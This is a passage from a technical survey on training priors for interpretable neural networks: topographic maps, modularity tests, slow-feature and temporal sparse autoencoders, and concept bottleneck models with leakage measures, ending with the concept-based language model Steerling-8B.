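In much of the brain's cortex, neighbouring cells respond to similar things. Topographic networks imitate this by placing units on a grid and training neighbours to behave alike. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small, with 784 units per layer on a 28-by-28 grid. For pairs of units in small neighbourhoods, they measured how strongly the units' activity was correlated and how close together the units were. The extra loss for each layer is

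½ · (1 − correlation between similarity of activity and closeness)

This is 0 if closer units are always more alike, in exact proportion to their closeness, and ½ if distance makes no difference.

The topographic model developed separate areas for nouns and verbs. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. The score was 0.48 for the topographic model and 0.11 for an otherwise identical model without the spatial loss. Blurring the activity to imitate a brain scan raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.60. Blurring alone can therefore create much of the apparent organisation, and the same risk applies to smoothed explanations of image classifiers.

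The spatial loss raised the model's prediction loss on new text from 2.966 to 3.075, a rise in perplexity from 19.4 to 21.7. The model's score on a grammar test fell from 0.76 to 0.71, but its average on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68, perhaps because the spatial loss reduced overfitting.

A map can be smooth without being meaningful. *Topoformer* (2025) describes language models that use local connections to organise their units, but reports that the dimensions of organisation "were not easily interpreted". When Rathi and colleagues tested one of these models, its noun–verb map had a Moran's I of 0.66, higher than their own model's, but only about 11% of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) apply a similar idea to weights, training a grid of them to resemble a blurred copy of itself. They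 say that topography improves interpretability, but their experiments measure efficiency and similarity to the brain. In their image classifiers, the strongest topographic setting reduced performance by 25%.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested interpretability more directly. They trained vision transformers on 100 image classes with a penalty on differences between neighbouring units' weights. To see which units mattered for a class, they copied the activity of the 16 units it activated most from an image of that class into an image of another class, and measured how much the output scores changed. They divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units.

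| | No spatial penalty | Strong spatial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the class's units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between the class's units (random units: 10.62) | 10.60 | 9.95 |
| Selectivity of single units (0 to 1) | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 59.6% |

The penalty made a class's most active units more influential but did not make single units more selective. Ranka and colleagues conclude that it organises circuits rather than individual units. The distances support a weaker conclusion, because the 16 units were only 6% closer together than without the penalty and hardly formed a cluster. A concentration of activity in fewer units might partly explain the higher ratio. The result also comes from only three networks per setting, and the difference is not statistically significant if each network counts once.

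*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an organised region. They took an existing model that handles images, sound and text, placed all its layers on one continuous sheet, and trained it further with a spatial loss. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision system that responded most selectively to faces almost abolished its ability to identify faces, but largely preserved its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. When they boosted 15% of the face units, its output indicated a face for nearly every image. The model trained with the spatial loss scored 43.8% on a test combining images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for a version trained without it, so the prior did not measurably reduce accuracy here. They also trained the model to reproduce the original model's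 outputs, which probably helped preserve its abilities.

### Modules that are not aligned with units

These methods try to give each module its own units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network can have modules even when they share units. A rotation can spread two computations over the same population of units, just as it can spread two features over the same two units, while keeping the computations separate along directions that don't line up with individual units.

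Their test comes from the study of brain damage. If an injury impairs speech but not vision, speech may be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. If another injury impairs vision but not speech, this explanation fails, and the two abilities must depend on at least partly separate machinery. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

To apply the test to a network, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's activity by a matrix and divide the resulting coordinates into a group for task A, a group for task B and a remainder. They train the matrix so that a simple readout from each group can perform its own task. They then run the network with group A set to zero at every step, converting back to the original units each time, and measure accuracy on both tasks. They repeat this for group B. The separation score is

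(smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that removing group A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while removing group B lowers it by 0.50 on task B and 0.05 on task A. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If either removal damaged both tasks equally, the score would be zero.

Saha and colleagues applied the test to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activity forward. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

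| What the matrix may do | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Assign whole units to tasks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate the activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Apply any reversible linear map, within a limit on stretching | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the units of the tanh network would conclude that the two tasks share everything. A more thorough search for the best assignment of units raised the network's score only to 0.08. These figures are for two tasks that need different computations. When one task included the other, or the two shared their main computation, no score exceeded 0.052 in either kind of network.

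Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough matrix could create an apparent separation in any network. They used ten tanh networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, so flexibility alone does not produce the separation.

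The same networks show why removing activity is a better test than reading information from it. One direction predicted 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a group of 15 dimensions lowered accuracy by about 39 points on motion and by less than 4 on colour.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content from artistic style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models. They then checked whether images or sentences that were close together in each group of coordinates shared the corresponding property. In one image model, neighbours in the style coordinates were 16 times as likely to share a style as neighbours in the content coordinates. When the method could only assign whole units, the ratio was 1.1. This shows that the model holds the two kinds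 of information in separable form. It doesn't show that the model uses them separately, because the study did not remove either kind to see what the model could still do.

### Whether training creates modules or reveals them

If a prior only reveals modules that ordinary training would have produced anyway, it should raise the separation score for whole units but not the score for the best linear map. If it creates modules, both scores should rise. Comparing softplus with tanh illustrates this test, although nobody chose softplus to make these networks interpretable. Softplus scored 0.59 higher than tanh for whole units and 0.23 higher for linear maps. It seems to have aligned the modules with units and also made them somewhat more separate, though this result comes from one pair of tasks.

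In brain-inspired modular training, the distance penalty could create structure, while the swaps can only reveal it because they leave the network's function unchanged. For modular addition, however, earlier researchers had already found circular arrangements of numbers in ordinary networks, though they needed extra analysis to find the right directions. The main gain from modular training in this case was that the circles lined up with units, which made that search unnecessary.

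Topographic training may also reveal existing structure in a network more than it creates new structure. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can also find and suppress selective units in models without a spatial layout, and their own model matched the response patterns of human brain regions about as well without the spatial loss as with it. However, Deb and colleagues found that networks with stronger topography used fewer effective dimensions, and that lower accuracy did not explain this. Rearranging the units of a trained network cannot change its number of effective dimensions. Ranka and colleagues suggest such a rearrangement as a control for future work, which would help show how much of their own result depends on training.

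A prior that only reveals modules can still be useful, because finding modules after training needs supervision. Saha and colleagues have to name two functions in advance and supply examples of each, which is the kind of extra information the impossibility theorem requires. Their map shows where the network performs each function, but not how. It also cannot help if a network has no separate parts, as may be true of the fractured skull network. Brain-inspired modular training needs neither the names nor the examples, and it exposed three cooperating modules that Liu and colleagues had not expected. But the layout depends partly on chance. Adding noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections in the addition network's later layers.

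## Continuity over time and across processing steps

Someone who watches a dog run across a garden sees the same dog and the same garden for several seconds, while the light reaching each point of the retina changes many times a second. People mostly keep track of things that last, such as objects, places and topics of conversation. A continuity prior favours features that change slowly or rarely. It needs ordered data, such as video or text, and the order provides some of the extra information that disentanglement requires according to the impossibility theorem.

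### The slowest features in a signal

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) turned this idea into a learning method in *Slow Feature Analysis*, and Wiskott (2003) explains the reasoning in a theoretical supplement. The objects around us usually change over several seconds, but a small eye movement can change a receptor's input almost at once. If a network computes a slowly varying feature from such fast signals, the feature probably describes the objects.

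Write y₁, y₂ and so on for the network's outputs, and ⟨ ⟩ for an average over time. Each output yⱼ in turn minimises its mean squared rate of change,

⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩

under three constraints:

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1
- ⟨yₖ · yⱼ⟩ = 0 for every earlier output yₖ

Without the first two constraints, the best output would be a constant, which is perfectly slow but carries no information. The third prevents later outputs from copying earlier ones and orders the outputs by slowness.

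*Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, an illustrated guide to the algorithm, uses the example of a point that rocks quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola drifts slowly up and down. Neither coordinate changes slowly, so the algorithm adds squares and products of the coordinates to its inputs. It then rescales the enlarged set of inputs so that every direction has variance 1, and picks the direction in which the signal changes least. The result is the vertical position minus a suitable multiple of the squared horizontal position, which leaves only the drift.

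Two sine waves, S and F, show why slowness can separate sources. Suppose S has a period of 100 steps, F has a period of 10, and both have variance 1. A sine wave with variance 1 and period P has a mean squared rate of change of (2π/P)².

| Output (variance 1 in every case) | Mean squared rate of change |
|---|---|
| S alone | 0.004 |
| F alone | 0.39 |
| Equal mixture, (S + F)/√2 | 0.20 |
| Mixture in which F supplies a tenth of the variance | 0.04 |

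Adding even a small share of F makes the output change much faster, so the slowest output is S alone. The second output must be uncorrelated with the first, so it is F. A rotated code would mix S and F and therefore do worse on the objective.

The method can't separate sources that vary equally fast. If F also had a period of 100 but was a quarter of a cycle out of step with S, the equal mixture would score (0.004 + 0.004)/2 = 0.004, the same as either source alone. Wiskott proves more generally that outputs of equal speed can be rotated among themselves without affecting the objective. If an object wanders from side to side as quickly as up and down, the method could therefore learn one output for each diagonal instead of one for each axis.

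In Wiskott and Sejnowski's simulations, a layered network learned to recognise one-dimensional objects regardless of their position, size, rotation or contrast, and to a lesser degree their illumination. It generalised to new objects after training on only a few, but performed worse when it had to learn several of these invariances at once.

Wiskott also showed that when the input places no limits on the output, the ideal output is half a cosine wave stretched over the whole recording. A very flexible network could come close to this by memorising the frames and tracking how much of the recording has passed. Its output would change more slowly than anything in the scene and would be unrelated to the objects.

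### Rare changes instead of slow ones

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames, using YouTube videos and footage filmed from a car. The changes were sparse, meaning that most were tiny and a few were large.

Their model, SlowVAE, is a variational autoencoder trained on pairs of frames. In addition to the usual terms, its loss includes a penalty based on a Laplace prior over changes. For codes z at two successive moments, the prior contributes

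λ · (sum over i of |zᵢ(now) − zᵢ(before)|)

Unlike slow feature analysis, which penalizes squared changes, SlowVAE penalizes absolute changes, so it can separate factors that change equally fast. For example, when an object moves one unit to the right, the squared changes add up to 1 whether the code has separate coordinates for horizontal and vertical position or a version rotated by 45 degrees. The absolute changes add up to 1 in the separate coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones, so SlowVAE prefers the separate ones. This preference depends on factors usually changing one at a time. If objects moved only along diagonals, the rotated code would have the lower penalty.

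Klindt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the learned coordinates match the true factors except for their order and sign. The proof assumes that the factors start out as independent Gaussians and change independently, with equally sparse changes. It also assumes that different factor values always produce different images and that the model reproduces the distribution of image pairs exactly. Any remixing of the factors that left this distribution unchanged would have to preserve lengths and distances, so it could only be a rotation or a reflection. Sparse changes rule out everything except swapping coordinates and flipping their signs. If the changes were Gaussian, every rotation would remain possible. In the experiments, a version of the model with a Gaussian prior on changes did much worse.

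Real scenes break several of these conditions. One object can hide another, so different scenes can look the same, and an object approaching the camera changes in both position and apparent size. Klindt and colleagues therefore also tested the model where the theorem does not strictly apply. The table gives the average rank correlation between each true factor and its matched coordinate, where 100 is perfect. The other two methods, permutation-contrastive learning and Ada-GVAE, also learn from pairs of images.

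| Image pairs | Permutation-contrastive learning | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, sparse changes | 67.9 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
| Simple shapes, changes of any size equally likely | 41.6 | 46.0 | 58.8 |
| Simple shapes, movements copied from videos | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 |

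SlowVAE's lead is statistically significant in the second and last rows. It had no advantage on shapes with movements copied from videos. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the measure may partly explain this, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn but gets a different label. They used the same settings on every dataset, which is a practical strength because Locatello and colleagues had found that good settings rarely carry over to new data.

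For the pedestrians, the displayed coordinates correspond to vertical position, horizontal position and size, which anyone can understand. But the model saw only outlines, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform on video in which thousands of things vary.

### Slow features that do not matter

Some of the features that change most slowly in a video are irrelevant. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested networks that learn by predicting the representation of later video frames. The videos showed a moving dot, and the test measured how accurately its position could be recovered from the representation. The method worked when there was no background noise and when the noise changed in every frame. It failed when the noise stayed fixed throughout a video, probably because the networks encoded the noise and ignored the dot. Adding a stationary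 dot caused a similar drop in accuracy. Networks trained to reconstruct the frames performed well with fixed noise unless it was strong.

*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found the same failure in two architectures that are trained to distinguish true continuations of a recording from false ones. A pattern that differs between recordings but persists within each one makes this task easy, so training does little to make the networks learn anything else. The proposed fix is to take the false continuations from the same recording as the true one, so that the pattern no longer distinguishes them.

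*H-JEPA* (2026) defines the extreme case, slow-feature collapse, as a code that depends only on the background and stays constant throughout an episode. To counter this, it adds a training task in which the network infers an agent's action from what happened before and after it. The same task also worked well in the 2022 experiments, but the representation covered only what the agent controlled and missed other useful dots.

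A collapsed code might be easy to interpret, since people easily understand the concept of a background. So continuity can favour features that people recognise without favouring the ones that matter for a task.

### What sparse autoencoders assume about text

Researchers have mostly applied continuity priors to language models after training, in the design of sparse autoencoders. These priors therefore do not change the features the model learned in ordinary training.

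A standard sparse autoencoder handles each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and because a penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, the corresponding prior is a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ·R(z₁)) × … × exp(−λ·R(z_T))

Here zₜ is the code for token t and R is the sparsity penalty. The prior is a product of identical terms, so it treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution. A long passage about photosynthesis would therefore give no information about whether the next token also concerns photosynthesis.

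Lubana and colleagues found that real activity is far from independent across tokens. They measured how much of a token's activity could be rebuilt as a weighted sum of the activity at earlier tokens, and a context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would arise by chance. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance if activity were spread evenly over all dimensions, and more if it were uneven. The number of dimensions the activity occupied also grew over the course of a text, whereas under the standard prior about the same number of items should be active at every token.

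They also proved that if activity varies in at least as many dimensions as the number of items the autoencoder may use, some nearly identical points must get different sets of items. A topic that drifts slightly can then appear to jump, which may contribute to feature splitting. Autoencoders similarly lose continuity on video. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames was 0.435 in the image network DINOv2 and 0.277 in the autoencoder's code. A training loss that rewards continuity raised the code's correlation only to 0.299.

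### A predictable part and a novel part

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activity x at each token into a part predictable from the context and a novel part. It minimises

‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λ·R(z_n)

where z_p is the predictable code, z_n is the novel code and D is a shared dictionary. An attention layer builds z_p from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder then encodes what is left. Only the novel code has to be sparse, and only the novel code is assumed to be independent over time. "Predictable" is a slightly generous name, because the current token helps to determine how much weight each earlier token gets.

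The method reconstructed activity in Gemma 2 2B about as accurately as standard sparse autoencoders. To see what each code captured, Lubana and colleagues split the model's activity into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each code was to these components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
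| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard sparse autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The test of whether the slow part follows a story's plot used 50 stories, written by GPT-5, with clear boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, while standard codes showed little similarity in either case. Tokens from the same event are also closer together in the text, so any smooth code would show some of this difference. The maps of similarity between tokens are stronger evidence because they show blocks that roughly match the events, whereas smoothness alone would make similarity fade gradually with distance.

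Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "the old man" as a person, then realise that "man" is a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". Grouping words by the similarity of their codes produced the correct structure with the predictable part, but the misleading one with standard autoencoders. The similarities between subject, verb and object were also almost the same in both versions for the predictable part, but varied widely for the standard autoencoders.

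They interpret this as correct parsing, but the evidence is also consistent with a weaker interpretation. The language model computes its activity for "man" before it reaches "the boat", so that activity cannot reflect the phrase that resolves the ambiguity. At most, it can represent both interpretations. In addition, a slowly changing code will have similar values for neighbouring phrases whether or not it represents grammar.

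An intervention provides more direct evidence that the model uses the slow part. The model read a random walk through a network of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the predictable code at the last token with the code for another word. For four of the nine words, the model's next prediction changed to fit the new position. No other code they tried gave them this control.

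The readable features, however, are mostly in the novel part. Lubana and colleagues show examples that respond to optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, much like the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The predictable part has no limit on how many items are active, and the researchers interpret it mainly through maps and similarities. Their method therefore makes the slow information visible but does not yet divide it into features that someone could name individually.

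### Rewarding similar codes at neighbouring tokens

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) look for slow features that can be named. (Their method is different from the one Lubana and colleagues called "Temporal SAE" in a 2026 conference paper.) They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, such as a topic, and leave the rest for details, such as a plural ending. The high-level features must reconstruct the activity as well as they can by themselves, and the others fill in what is missing.

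A further term in the loss makes the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens similar. Let z be a token's high-level code, z⁻ the code of the token before it, and s the cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction and 0 for codes at right angles. The term for each token is

−log [ exp(s(z, z⁻)) / (sum over all pairs in the batch of exp(s(z, their z⁻))) ]

together with a mirror-image term for the preceding token. With two pairs from different texts, a code that matches its own predecessor perfectly and is at right angles to the other gives −log(e/(e + 1)) = 0.31. A code that is the same everywhere gives −log(1/2) = 0.69. The comparison with other texts thus penalises constant features, as the variance constraint does in slow feature analysis.

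In tests on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B, simple classifiers predicted the subject of an exam question better from these codes than from standard ones, with little or no drop in accuracy on parts of speech. They also identified which question a token came from more accurately, but the training loss optimizes for that almost directly. The comparison with other texts contributed to the gains, since accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for question when Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on squared change.

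They also raised the activity of 30 features and checked whether the model's text reflected the corresponding concept and still made sense. The temporal features balanced the two better than standard features, which often made the model repeat a word. But the automated interpretability scores, which are based on a language model's descriptions of the features, did not improve. On Pythia, the temporal autoencoder scored 0.81 and a standard one scored 0.85. On Gemma, both scored 0.83.

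### Letting each feature have its own timescale

Dividing features into high-level and low-level groups in advance is an assumption. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first checked whether ordinary sparse autoencoder features persist. After a feature was active, the model's activity stayed closer to that feature's direction for many tokens, and it did so for longer in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. Some persistence therefore exists in the model without any temporal prior.

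Their autoencoder learns how long each feature lasts. Feature j has a state h that combines its previous state with its new activation a:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ · hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ(t)

If λⱼ is 0.5, the state halves after one token without new activation. If λⱼ is 0.99, halving takes about 69 tokens. Training raises λⱼ only where retaining the feature's state helps reconstruct later activity. Most features' states decayed quickly, and a few decayed very slowly.

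The slow features carried the kind of information the prior is supposed to find. Choosing the slowest features, without using labels, predicted a text's subject almost as well as choosing features with labels. In another test, Gemma 2 2B read records of AI agents that had encountered a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text such as an email or web page. Slow features still indicated the injection hundreds of tokens later, when the accuracy of fast features had fallen towards chance. Changing the model's activity along the slow features' directions also changed its answer about whether an injection had occurred.

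Yet slow features were harder to explain. The table gives Luo and colleagues' automated interpretability scores.

| Features | Pythia-160m | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 50% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Slowest 1% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK) | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Part of the gap may come from the test, which uses activations at single tokens. Slow features tend to receive new activation at punctuation and conjunctions, so the words at which they activate reveal little about the topic they track. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that slower features are easier to understand.

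Luo and colleagues also found that features in the two groups from Bhalla and colleagues' method did not clearly differ in how long they persisted. On a separate measure of smoothness, the high-level group was smoother than the low-level group on Gemma, as in the original paper, but less smooth on Pythia, the reverse of the original result.

### Describing whole passages

Conceptual features often activate at scattered positions rather than persisting from token to token, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They therefore average a model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on the average. A feature can then describe the turn even if it was active at only a few positions.

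In one example, a chatbot wrongly states that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The features for single tokens relate to digits and numerical reasoning, while those for the whole turn include one for wrong answers to such puzzles. Der and colleagues picked such examples by hand to show the contrast. Averaging also discards detail. When they applied the turn-level autoencoder to single tokens, its mean squared error was 1.8 times the mean squared size of the activity, which is worse than returning zero every time.

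Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, separated the effect of averaging from the effect of prediction. One of their autoencoders reconstructs the average activity over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Another receives the same average but predicts the average of a neighbouring passage. They compared both with a standard autoencoder and a temporal one of the kind Bhalla and colleagues designed, all trained on activity from Qwen3.5-9B.

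A feature counted as high-level if most of its strongest examples shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. In a random sample, 34.8% of the averaging autoencoder's features met this standard, compared with 17.2% for the standard autoencoder. The autoencoders were also searched for features that detect backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. After telltale words such as "wait" were removed from the text, the averaging autoencoder still detected 66% of cases, while the standard and temporal ones detected less than 5%. On the original wording, the temporal autoencoder was the best at detecting reasoning.

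Prediction helped most with matching passages from the same document that shared few words. With prediction, the right passage was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder. But training an autoencoder to predict the next passage does not reward it for keeping information that doesn't help with that prediction, even if the model relies on it. Its features may be easier to recognise but capture less of what the model computes.

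All these methods depend on a link between continuity and meaning, which can fail in two ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a repeated word can produce a stable feature without any continuity of meaning, and that an important contrast may be easy to predict from context and so fall outside the novel part. They propose experiments that vary meaning, repeated wording and new information independently.

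### Continuity from layer to layer

A network also processes each input in steps, one layer after another. In residual networks, which include most transformers, each layer adds a correction f to the residual stream h:

h(next layer) = h + f(h)

If each layer makes only small corrections, the representation changes gradually, and a reader may be able to follow one feature as successive layers refine it. Penalising large corrections could encourage this. The studies above do not show whether that would help interpretation, because they all apply continuity over time rather than across layers.

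The choice of penalty would matter here, as it does for video. Applying the same rotation to the residual stream at every layer doesn't change the sum of squares of each correction, so a penalty on squares would not align features with individual units. A penalty on absolute values would favour corrections that change only a few units. In the sparse language model of Takahashi and colleagues, the "work" unit kept its meaning across nearly all layers without any such penalty.

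Too much continuity could also interfere with the computation. Lubana and colleagues found that their method worked best in the middle layers. About 81% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that late layers discard context that the model no longer needs for choosing the next token, and a strong penalty on change between layers would discourage this.

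## Human concepts and human judgements as training signals

Sparsity, modularity and continuity are researchers' guesses about the form of human thought. A more direct approach is to train a network on concepts people have named or judgements they have made. Visitors to Picbreeder similarly shaped networks by choosing which pictures to breed, although nobody asked them what the parts of a network should mean.

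### Predicting through a list of concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It splits a network into two parts. A concept predictor g turns the input x into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and a label predictor f computes the answer from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include a hooked bill and a white breast, and the answer would be the species. Each training example needs concept labels c as well as the correct answer y, and joint training minimises

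L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · (sum over i of L(gᵢ(x), cᵢ))

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises scores that disagree with the concept labels. If f is linear, the answer is a weighted sum of named concepts. A user who notices a wrong score can correct it and see how the answer changes.

The design often lowers accuracy. The bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the concept list omits, as Gao and colleagues explain in their survey of interpretable language models. If two species differ only in leg colour and the list doesn't include leg colour, even correct concept labels cannot distinguish them. Some designs therefore add a side channel that lets unnamed information bypass the concepts.

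### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can also carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a collection contains only gulls and terns, all with white breasts. The concept predictor gives "white breast" a score of 0.95 for gulls and 0.85 for terns. Both scores correctly indicate a white breast, but a label predictor can tell the two species apart with a threshold of 0.9. The explanation would then be that a bird is a gull because its breast is white, even though terns have white breasts too.

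*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

max(0, I(score, y)/H(y) − I(true concept, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or the true concept reduces it. In the bird example, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak.

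Joint training encourages leakage, because any information in the scores that improves the answer lowers the first term of the loss. But *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage when the concept predictor was trained first, without the task. They demonstrated it on handwritten digits, using concepts for only two of the ten digits. A score between 0 and 1 depends on many details of an image, and a label predictor can learn to use them.

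*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test for leakage, which occurs when a model's predictions rely on information in its concept scores other than what the concepts mean. The test gives each training image another image's concept labels but keeps its correct answer, then retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that uses only what the concepts mean should fail. A second test replaces a model's own concept scores with values based on the true concepts, which lowers accuracy if the label predictor had relied on anything else in the scores. The label-free concept bottleneck, an existing design, leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the class from the exact strength of its concept scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

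Accuracy alone cannot reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak different amounts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing how well a simple classifier can predict the answer from the concepts least related to it. If the classifier does better with predicted concepts than with true ones, the predicted concepts must carry extra information.

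*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs. The table also shows how much more information the predicted concepts contain about one another than the true concepts do.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
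| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not be reliable. A low score can also mislead. The energy-based model in the last row hardly leaks through its concepts because it predicts the answer from the image instead. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as leakage too, but notes that removing them can greatly reduce performance.

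### A language model with 134,928 concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter language model as the first whose every output token can be traced to the input, to human concepts and to training data. Unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

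No list of concepts broad enough for general text existed, so Guide Labs made one. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The company grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 known concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training text with them. The concepts therefore reflect human thinking mostly indirectly, through language models trained on human writing. Guide Labs asked people to judge a sample of the names, but that study tested the list, not the trained model.

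Steerling-8B is a transformer that learns to fill in masked tokens. Its concept layer comes after all the transformer's other layers and just before the output. For each token, it splits the final activity h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is a weighted sum of vectors for the known concepts.
- u is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels during training.
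- ε is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts leave unexplained.

The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the known concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

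The labels apply to whole passages, so training cannot tell the model which token expresses a concept. Instead, it combines the concept's activations k₁, k₂ and so on into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, this is 0.75. The loss compares the result with the label. Other loss terms train the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones leave out and discourage overlap between the two groups. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that researchers interpret a discovered concept by finding the words it makes more likely. This method identifies the concept's effect on the output, but not what activates it.

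To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept predictions with the labels early in training, so the output layer had to learn to use activations that contained only the labels. The company gradually reduced these replacements, and by the end of training the model used only its own predictions, as it must when it writes new text. Leakage could therefore still develop as the replacements were reduced, and none of the company's four main measures of interpretability tests for hidden information inside a known concept.

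### What the residual lets through

The residual is defined as ε = h − k − u, so k, u and ε always sum to h, and the output layer receives the same activity as it would without the concept layer. Anyone could split any network's activity this way using arbitrary vectors, so the exact sum does not show whether the concepts matter. Recalculating the residual after changing a concept's activation would cancel the change.

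What could make the concepts matter is the training. Guide Labs randomly removed parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model could not depend on it completely. The company then measured the concepts' share of the score for a word:

(|k's contribution| + |u's contribution|) / (|k's contribution| + |u's contribution| + |ε's contribution|)

The finished model averaged 87.6%. This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction depends on concepts that people named. It can also be high when the concepts' contributions cancel out. If the known concepts (k) contribute 10, the discovered concepts (u) contribute −10 and the residual (ε) contributes 3, the concepts' share is 20/23, or 87%, although the total equals the residual's contribution.

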